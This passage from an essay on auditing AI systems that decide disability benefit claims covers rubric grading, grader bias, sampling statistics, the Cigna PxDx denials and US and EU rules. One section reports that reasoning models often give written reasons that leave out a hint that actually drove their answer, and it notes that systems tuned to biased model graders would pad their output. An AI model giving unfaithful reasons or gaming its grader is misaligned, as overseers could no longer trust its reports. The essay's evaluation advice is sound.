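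Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5 this time. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* also describes a flaw in the original design. The judges followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, though the difference could have been chance. Even if it was real, the design could not show whether judges obey firm rules more readily or only prefer to apply the law of the place where an accident happened.

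### Why following the law more often may not be better judging

Posner and Saran argue that the human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a person can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They therefore don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Law students follow rules more strictly than experienced judges do, and in a 2026 lecture Posner asked his audience whether they would want students as judges (reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

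Lay people can be strict about rules too. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), lay subjects expected courts to enforce contract terms that they found unfair and that nobody had truly agreed to. All eight models in the study showed the same pattern, and most were closer to the lay subjects than to legal professionals. So a model's strictness isn't in itself a sign of legal expertise.

A standard also leaves room for disagreement. The 52 percent score is based on one answer being correct under South Dakota's standard, but a judge who weighed the state's connections to the accident differently may have been using the discretion the standard allows.

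The war crimes experiment supports this defense better than the accident experiment does. In the war crimes case, the judges responded to something that many people would consider morally relevant. In the accident case, they followed the law only about half the time, and sympathy doesn't explain when they departed from it. Some may have been avoiding a law they thought unjust. But Posner also said in his lecture that judges in this experiment occasionally made factual or legal errors, and a judge who applies the wrong state's law by mistake isn't exercising wisdom.

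The case for strictness is stronger for a benefits agency than for an appeal court, because the agency's adjudicators have no authority to rewrite the rules and two claimants with the same injury should get the same answer. Suppose a claimant must apply within 60 days of an injury unless he has good cause for being late, and he spent the first 70 days in a coma. A system that refuses him for missing the deadline has ignored the exception, so it hasn't applied the rule strictly. If the rule had no exception, the refusal would be legally correct but plainly harsh, and the system should pass the claim to someone with the power to change the outcome.

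### Five items and one sample denial

A grader needs something more definite than an impression of good reasoning, such as a *rubric*, which breaks the judgment into items that two people can check separately. Posner noted that models write polished opinions that can be hard to distinguish from human ones, so the items should require checking the file and the rule, and give no credit for polish.

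Take the warehouse worker with the back injury again. Suppose that he qualifies for a benefit if his injury prevents him from doing any full-time work for at least 12 months, and that his file contains three main documents:

- His doctor's report of January, on page 4, says he can't lift more than 5 kilograms or sit for more than 20 minutes at a time.
- The hospital scan on page 11 shows a disc pressing on a nerve.
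- The agency's medical examiner wrote in March, on page 17, that he can lift 10 kilograms, sit for six hours a day and stand for two.

An AI system writes this decision:

> You qualify if your injury prevents you from doing any full-time work for at least 12 months. Your doctor says you cannot lift more than 5 kilograms (page 4). Our medical examiner found that you can lift 10 kilograms, sit for six hours a day and stand for two (page 17). We prefer the examiner's report because it is more recent and is consistent with your scan, which shows no pressure on a nerve (page 11). You cannot return to warehouse work, but you could do a full-time desk job, so we refuse your claim.

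| Item | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| States the current rule correctly, with any exception that matters | Pass | The test is right, and no exception applies |
| Deals with the main evidence in the claimant's favor | Fail | It leaves out the doctor's limit on sitting, which matters most for a desk job |
| Every cited page supports the statement made about it | Fail | The scan does show pressure on a nerve |
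| Gives a reason for preferring one piece of conflicting evidence | Pass | It gives two reasons, although one of them rests on the misread scan |
| The conclusion follows from the rule and the stated findings | Pass | Six hours of sitting and two of standing make a full working day |

The decision passes three of the five items, but "60 percent" would describe it poorly because both failures concern whether the man can sit at a desk, and the refusal depends on that. He may still not qualify, since the examiner could be right about how long he can sit, but the reasons given don't establish that.

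As with the earlier checklists, a grader who saw only the decision would probably pass it on every item. Finding the two failures requires reading pages 4 and 11, so the grader, whether a person or a program, needs the whole file.

### Checking the grader

Having experts apply a rubric is slow and expensive, so an agency could have a second language model do most of the grading. Experts would check a sample of its grades, and the agency would need to know how well they agree with the model.

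The simple percentage of agreement is misleading when most decisions pass. Suppose an expert and a model grader each mark the same 100 decisions, each passes 90, and they agree on 90. That sounds excellent. But two graders who each passed 90 percent at random would agree on 82 percent of decisions, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A common statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

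$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example both graders pass 85 decisions and both fail five, so the model missed half of the ten decisions that the expert failed. An agency should look at this miss rate first, because a grader that passed everything would also agree with the expert 90 percent of the time.

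Experts also disagree with each other, so a model's agreement with an expert should be compared with the agreement between two experts. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement among people than among models on its legal questions, even across different model families, settings and wordings. This consistency makes models attractive as graders, but it also means that three model graders from three companies may all give the same opinion. They may also all overlook the same kind of error, in which case adding a fourth won't help.

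Other research has found models much less consistent. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) concludes that their legal interpretations are unstable and do not match human judgments. In a test reported by the National Law Review, older Claude models did not always reach the same conclusion from identical prompts. The most consistent one, Sonnet 4, gave matching reasoning and outcomes only 57 percent of the time on complex legal tasks. On multiple-choice questions like those in a bar exam, consistency was 97 to 100 percent.

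The difference between tasks probably explains much of the conflict between these findings. It is also another reason to break a rubric into narrow items, because "Does page 11 support this sentence?" is closer to a multiple-choice question than "Is this decision well reasoned?"

### Longer reasons and familiar style

Model graders also often give higher scores to longer texts and to texts that resemble their own output, though these traits have little to do with quality. An AI decision-maker tuned to score well with such a grader would pad its reasons, and a vendor whose system is built on the same model as the grader would have an unfair advantage.

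One remedy is to estimate these preferences and subtract them. The evaluator has the grader compare many pairs of texts and fits a formula such as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = q + b\,\Delta L + s$$

where *P* is the probability that the grader prefers the first text, *q* is the difference in quality, Δ*L* is the first text's extra length in hundreds of words, and *s* is the advantage it gets from being in the grader's own style. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and neither text has a style advantage. Between two equally good decisions, one with 200 extra words would win 60 percent of the comparisons, and one with 400 extra words would win 69 percent. Setting Δ*L* and *s* to zero gives an estimate of what the grader would choose on quality alone.

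This correction can go too far, because a decision that deals with more of the evidence is usually longer for a good reason. It helps more to grade each decision on the five-item rubric instead of asking which text is better. The grader has to quote the passage in the file that supports each mark, so 400 words of padding don't help a decision pass an item. The evaluator can also rewrite all the decisions into one template before grading, so that style reveals less about which system wrote them, and use a grader from a different company. When two texts have to be compared, the grader should see them in both orders, and the evaluator should discount a preference that changes with the order.

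The arguments that a decision-maker reads can have a similar effect. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this by giving a model judge the facts, a summary of the legal issue and an argument for each side written by an advocate model. An agency could adapt the design by keeping the facts and the law the same and replacing a claimant's clumsy letter with a well-written one that makes the same points. If claimants win more often with the well-written letter, those who can afford a lawyer have an advantage that no rubric for the decision's reasons would reveal.

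### Good reasons that are not the real ones

A decision can pass all five items and still not explain why the system decided as it did. Suppose a model has learned to refuse claims from a certain town more often. It refuses the warehouse worker's claim for that reason, then writes a careful account of the examiner's report. The stated reasons may be sound and may even justify the refusal, but they didn't produce it. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

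Posner said that models produce plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He lists this uncertainty among the main obstacles to replacing judges. A rubric can't resolve it because it covers only the written reasons and the case file.

In the usual experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that suggests a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint must have influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In tests published in 2025, reasoning models that had followed such a hint usually didn't mention it. The tests mostly used exam-style questions, not case files, so the rate in adjudication could be higher or lower. But the result shows that an agency shouldn't treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it decided.

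An agency can test a system on the agency's own cases by taking a real file, changing one fact that should make no legal difference, such as the claimant's name, and having the system decide both versions. Posner and Saran's experiments varied how sympathetic a party was, and GPT-5 passed.

To tell whether changing the name in a file affects the outcome, the agency first has to know how often the outcome changes when the same file is run again. In the test that the National Law Review reported, the best model on simple tasks still reached a different conclusion about once in 15 attempts. At that rate, running 1,000 unchanged files a second time would change about 67 outcomes. If changing the name in those files altered 100 outcomes, most of those changes would have nothing to do with the name.

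The direction of the changes is more revealing, because random changes should turn about as many grants into denials as denials into grants. If 75 of the 100 changes were from grant to denial and only 25 from denial to grant, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The new name would have reduced the number of grants by 50 in 1,000 files. If the name never appeared in the written reasons, they would be incomplete in those cases, however well they scored on the rubric.

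The agency could also reverse the test by changing a fact that the decision relies on. The sample decision relies on the examiner's finding that the man can sit for six hours. The agency could change that to one hour and run the file again. If the system still refuses the claim but gives a different reason, the finding about sitting probably did not decide the case, although the system may have had two sufficient reasons and mentioned only one.

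Choosing the fact to change takes some care, because a fact that looks irrelevant may matter under the rules. Many disability rules take the claimant's age into account, and his town could matter if eligibility depends on what jobs are available nearby. A system that passes a test with names may still fail one with nationality, so each result applies only to the fact that the agency changed.

### Judges rationalize too

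Human judges don't always give their real reasons, so it may seem unfair to expect a machine to give its own. In the war crimes experiment, judges were swayed by sympathy, which they would rarely cite in an opinion. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a study of parole hearings in which the share of favorable rulings fell steadily during a session and rose again after the judges' meal break. Judges don't cite an approaching meal break as a reason for denying parole. Critics of the study say the cases may not come up in random order, so hunger may explain less of the pattern than it seems to.

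The objection is largely right, and it also applies to the models' training. The models learn from judicial opinions and textbooks, which Posner calls the "official story" of the law. A model trained on reasons that judges wrote to justify their decisions may learn to write the same kind of justifications.

But this is a reason to test both people and machines, and it doesn't excuse the machines. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's biases with people's, which is fairer than comparing the model with an ideal judge. An agency may be right to replace biased adjudicators with a less biased system even if the system's reasons aren't fully faithful.

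A thousand human adjudicators have different prejudices, which partly cancel out across the caseload, and a claimant who loses before one may win before another on appeal. But a single model that is prejudiced against a town applies that prejudice to every claimant who lives there. The model is far easier to test, however. An agency can run the same file through it 50 times with 50 names in an afternoon, whereas a judge who has seen a case once will recognize it the second time.

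Posner still wants a person to decide the close cases. If a case comes down to a coin toss, he said, a human should toss the coin "so we can argue about it". A person can at least answer questions and take responsibility for the result, but arguing with her won't necessarily reveal her real reasons. An agency can test for those by giving different versions of the same file to different adjudicators, as researchers did in the experiments with the 31 and the 61 federal judges.

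## A scorecard for automated decisions with separate measures

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 10,000 disability claims a month. Its AI system reads each file and drafts a decision with reasons. In a typical month, it proposes to grant 6,000 claims and deny 4,000. The grants go out at once, but a human reviewer must approve each denial first. The agency wants to know how good the system is and whether a competing system would be better.

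The scorecard below keeps its measures apart. The owner of a line is whoever produces the figure and answers for it.

| Line | Definition | Data source | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Claims the system can decide in a month, with claims closed without a decision listed separately | Quarterly load test, case records | Operations |
| Median and 90th percentile wait | Days until half, and nine-tenths, of a month's new claims have a final decision | Case records | Operations |
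| Oldest case | Age of the oldest open claim | Case records | Operations |
| Wrongful denials | Share of denials that should have been grants | Blind re-decision of randomly chosen denials | Audit office |
| Wrongful grants | Share of grants that should have been denials | Blind re-decision of randomly chosen grants | Audit office |
| Graded reasons | Share of decisions that fail each item of a rubric | The same samples, checked against the files | Audit office |
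| Human review time | Minutes a reviewer spends in the file before approving a denial | Software logs | Head of review |

The audit office should not report to the head of operations, because it may then define errors leniently, as reviewers at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals did.

Each wait is counted from the day the claim arrives, and the count doesn't restart if someone sends the decision back. The waiting times cover every claim received, because an agency that times only its finished cases can improve its figures by leaving the slow ones unfinished. Suppose the agency decides 9,500 of March's claims within ten days and sets aside the remaining 500, which have the thickest files. The median and the 90th percentile are both ten days or less, however long those 500 people wait. Only the age of the oldest case keeps rising, so the scorecard needs a separate line for it.

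### Faster software and a longer queue

Paying people for each case they finish makes some sense because each case takes effort, but an automated system can decide another case for almost nothing. If computing comes to $2 a claim, the agency can have 1,000 more claims decided for $2,000, and paying the vendor a bonus on top of that would gain the agency very little. The vendor can't raise the count much anyway, since it depends on how many people apply. Clearing a backlog is valuable, but that benefit is already measured by shorter waits.

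So the agency should not reward throughput. It should set a minimum instead, for example that the system can handle 15,000 claims in a bad month. The audit office should check some of the decisions from the load test, because a system could pass the test by reading less of each file. The best argument for paying for throughput is that the vendor must keep spare computing power for the bad months, but the agency can pay a fixed price for that capacity, whether or not it uses it.

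The reviewers' time is now the scarce resource. Suppose the agency has ten reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for reading files, and a careful review takes 30 minutes. They can review 2,400 denials a month, but the system sends them 4,000. The other 1,600 join a queue, which reaches 9,600 after six months and would be no shorter if the software ran twice as fast.

The agency could hire seven more reviewers. It could also tell its ten current reviewers to finish each file in 18 minutes, which would clear the queue with no visible drawback. Or it could have the vendor adjust the system to propose fewer denials, and that last option is one reason to count wrongful grants.

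Costs add to the same pressure, because anyone looking for savings will look at the reviewers first. At $60 an hour, a 30-minute review costs $30, so reviewing 4,000 denials costs $120,000 a month. Computing for all 10,000 claims costs $20,000.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on Cigna, an American health insurer that had already cut this cost to almost nothing. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), was simpler than today's AI. It compared each bill with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepted a given test or treatment. If the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial.

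The doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Three doctors made at least 264,000 of the denials. At 1.2 seconds each, one reviewer at the imagined agency could clear the month's 4,000 denials in 80 minutes.

Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and a doctor both looked at it, so it was cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Reviewing those denials at even $200 each would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the estimated saving, which therefore depended on nobody reading the files.

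Cigna also estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. The doctor who developed PxDx said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. He could be right about many of them, since a quick denial can still be correct. The 1.2 seconds show that no doctor exercised any judgment, but to find the error rate, reviewers would have to decide a random sample of the claims again without seeing the original decisions.

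Cigna already sent its doctors a monthly spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The agency's scorecard includes much the same figure for the opposite purpose. A very short review counts as a warning, and nobody gets credit for speed.

Two Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. They alleged that Cigna had broken state insurance rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable". Judge Dale Drozd later ruled partly in Cigna's favor but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, Hilton reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

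By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a joint stipulation in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026). On 30 October, more than three years after they sued, the California plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). A second class action is under way in Connecticut.

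Logged review time can't confirm that a reviewer read the file. A reviewer who approves a denial after four seconds can't have read it, but one who leaves it open for half an hour may have been doing something else. The audit office can therefore also plant errors in some drafts, as suggested earlier for arbitrators. If the reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the catch rate is 60 percent, give or take 14 points. The office must remove these drafts before they reach a claimant.

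### How many decisions to check

Suppose the system's true error rate is *p* and the audit office checks *n* decisions chosen at random. In about 95 of every 100 such samples, the measured rate will be within this margin of the true one:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true error rate of 5 percent and 400 decisions, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.021$$

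or 2.1 percentage points. The office could easily measure 3 percent one month and 7 percent the next without any change in the system. For a margin of 1 point, it needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}825$$

Cutting the margin roughly in half therefore requires checking more than four times as many files. If the agency only wants the error rate for that month, checking 1,825 of its 10,000 decisions gives a slightly smaller margin, about ±0.9 points.

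If a full re-decision takes two hours, re-deciding 400 files a month takes about seven people, and re-deciding 1,825 takes about 30. Most agencies would choose the smaller sample and pool the results. Five months at 400 files each gives 2,000 decisions and a margin of error just under 1 percentage point. The pooled figure only makes sense if the system stays the same, so the agency would have to start a new pool after a major software update.

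A blind re-decision can also be wrong. Suppose the system gets 5 percent of claims wrong, and so does the person who decides them again, independently. On a yes-or-no question, they will disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

The disagreement rate is 9.5 percent, almost twice the system's true error rate. A third adjudicator should therefore settle the 38 or so disagreements in a sample of 400 without knowing which answer came from the machine. This check still misses the claims that both got wrong. There would be only one in 400 if their mistakes were independent, but could be many more if they weren't.

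### Separate samples for denials and rare groups

A random sample of 400 from all 10,000 decisions contains only about 160 denials. If 10 percent of denials are wrong, the margin of error on that figure is 4.6 percentage points. Drawing a separate sample of 400 denials reduces it to 2.9 points.

The office must then weight the results before calculating an overall rate. Suppose it finds 40 wrongful denials among 400 denials and seven wrongful grants among 400 grants. Simply adding them gives 47 errors in 800 decisions, or 5.9 percent. But denials are only 40 percent of the caseload, so the right figure is

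$$0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 1.75\% = 5.05\%$$

Errors are harder to detect in rare groups. Suppose 100 claimants a month have an unusual disease and the system gets 20 percent of their claims wrong. A random sample of 400 claims will include about four of theirs, and there is a 41 percent chance that all four decisions are correct and the office sees no problem. The office needs to check all 100 each month, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points after one month and 4 after four months.

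It should also name these groups in advance. If it compares 20 groups after the results are in, at least one will probably look unusually bad by chance.

### Floors first, then deadlines, then cost

To choose between systems, the agency sets its limits before it sees any bids, so that it can't adjust them to suit a vendor it already likes. Its quality floors require that at least 95 percent of denials and 95 percent of grants are right, and that no more than 10 percent of decisions fail an important item on the rubric. Systems that meet these floors must also decide 90 percent of claims within 30 days and leave none open beyond 90 days. The agency then buys the cheapest system that meets all of these limits.

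Suppose four vendors take part in a trial, reviewers check 1,000 denials and 1,000 grants from each, and all four would keep their oldest case under 90 days old.

| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 2.5% | 3.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Wrongful grants | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Decisions with failed reasons | 6% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 90th percentile wait | 24 days | 27 days | 6 days | 55 days |
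| Cost per claim | $14 | $9 | $3 | $8 |
| Result | Passes | Passes and wins | Fails on denials | Fails on waiting |

System C is by far the fastest and cheapest. If it denies 40 percent of claims, its overall error rate is 4.2 percent, so it would have met a single requirement of 95 percent accuracy. The separate count shows that it wrongly denies 360 people a month. But its grants are very reliable, so the agency could consider letting it grant claims and having people decide the rest.

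The agency can also calculate how much more it would pay to prevent each wrongful denial. A costs $50,000 a month more than B and would prevent 40 wrongful denials, which comes to $1,250 for each one. Officials who think a wrongful denial does more harm than that should buy A. The scorecard leaves this judgment to them, whereas a weighted total would have hidden it in the weights.

One drawback of the rule is that it rejects a system slightly below a floor even if that system would save every claimant two months of waiting. The earlier comparison of 20 careful decisions with 40 quick ones showed that the faster option can do more good overall. The agency should therefore have its current staff's decisions re-decided in the same way. If staff wrongly deny 8 percent, rejecting a system that wrongly denies 6 percent leaves claimants worse off. A sensible floor is at least as high as the current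 staff's performance, and setting it much higher needs a reason.

### Objections from buyers and vendors

The official who signs the contract may say that she needs one number. The rule gives her one answer, system B, and at the end she only has to compare prices. She may still want something simpler to show a minister. England's star ratings show how much a single grade can hide, but they don't prove that officials would buy better systems by following this rule.

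Floors also encourage work that is only just good enough, which is the threshold effect again. But when a random sample decides whether a system passes, a vendor that wants the contract has to aim well above the floor. Suppose the agency approves a system only if the upper end of the margin of error for its wrongful denial rate is below 5 percent. With 1,000 denials checked, a system can have at most 38 errors and still pass. A system with a true rate of 4.5 percent would pass about one time in six, while one with a true rate of 3 percent would pass about 94 percent of the time.

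That only changes the threshold, since the vendor still has no reason to cut its error rate from 3 percent to 1. The agency can give it one by adding the cost of correcting errors to each bid. This again puts a price on errors, but only for systems that have met every threshold. The arithmetic behind the pass rates is sound, but it is a guess whether vendors would respond to it by building better systems.

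The most serious objection is that keeping the measures separate does not stop people from gaming them. The UK Home Office checked fewer decisions when staff were busy, and US patent supervisors could choose which files to review.

*Independent sampling* has the best evidence among the remedies. The random draw at the Board of Veterans' Appeals let outside researchers discover that the Board's quality reviews weren't reducing appeals or remands. But an agency may not fix the problems that sampling finds.

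*Rotating test cases* means replacing the files used to test a system so that the vendor can't tune the system to them. The evidence for doing this comes from software, where hidden tests showed that many changes had raised only the public score. Nobody has shown the same for benefit claims. Live claims are always new, so they don't need rotating as long as the audit office draws its sample after the system has decided. The agency needs a bank of fresh test files mainly to compare vendors before it buys and to plant errors in the reviewers' queue.

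*Acceptable ranges* suit a measure like review time, where both extremes are bad. The agency might expect a median of 20 to 45 minutes and treat any median in that range as equally good. This method has the weakest support, because the good results that China's courts report could simply mean that their ranges are generous.

### US rules for high-impact AI

Federal agencies in the United States must already do some of this. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them, set the rules in a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). OMB classes AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or access to services. It presumes that AI used to decide benefit claims meets this test, even if a person has the final say. The presumption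 also covers AI that helps allocate care under public insurance, which seems to include Medicare's WISeR pilot.

An agency must test high-impact AI before using it and write an impact assessment that compares it with the existing process. It must keep monitoring the system, train its operators, and offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using a system that doesn't comply.

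None of these practices sets an accuracy level, a sample size or a minimum review time. An agency could follow them all and still use a system that wrongly denied 9 percent of claims. The memorandum requires an independent reviewer for the impact assessment, but this can be anyone in the agency who didn't help develop the system, which is a weaker check than an audit office outside the chain of command.

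An agency can avoid the requirements in two ways. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can also waive a requirement that would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with a large backlog might well argue that human review is such an impediment. It would have to publish a summary of its reasons and renew the waiver every year, so outsiders could at least see that it had waived the requirement.

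### The EU's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act also sets no accuracy figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a page with the text of the law, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the system's accuracy level and how it was measured. A buyer can check that declaration, but a provider could declare 95.8 percent overall for system C, and a buyer who didn't ask for more wouldn't learn about the 9 percent of denials.

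The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

Awareness of automation bias won't help much if a reviewer has 200 files to finish by Friday. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 journal article, similarly criticizes the law for focusing on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The agency sets the reviewers' workload, so a log of review time would cover a cause that the provider can't control.

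Whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on what it does for the official who decides. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes as high-risk, for example, an AI system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit, even though a case handler decides. A tool that only summarizes medical reports is exempt, provided the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This exemption is reasonable in principle, but in practice it depends on whether case handlers open the reports, which the agency would know only if it measured this.

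These duties were due to apply to benefit systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies meant to assess compliance were behind schedule. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, sets out the new timetable.

| | OMB memorandum | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Testing and monitoring, no figure | "Appropriate" level, declared by the provider |
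| Human oversight | Suitable oversight, timely human review, appeals | Overseers can override and stop the system |
| Exceptions | Certified pilots, waivers | Narrow supporting tasks |
| New benefit systems | Since April 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Benefit systems already in use | Since April 2026 | By 2 August 2030, or from December 2027 if their design changes significantly |

Under the last line, an agency that starts using a system in November 2027 and does not change its design can run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply. At 4,000 denials a month, that is about 130,000 denials.

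Neither set of rules would clearly have covered Cigna's reviews. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies and those working for them. In Europe, the Act's entry on health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, but the Commission excludes software that checks whether a claim is valid. A private insurer there could probably run something like PxDx without having to meet any of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, unless it was acting for a public authority.
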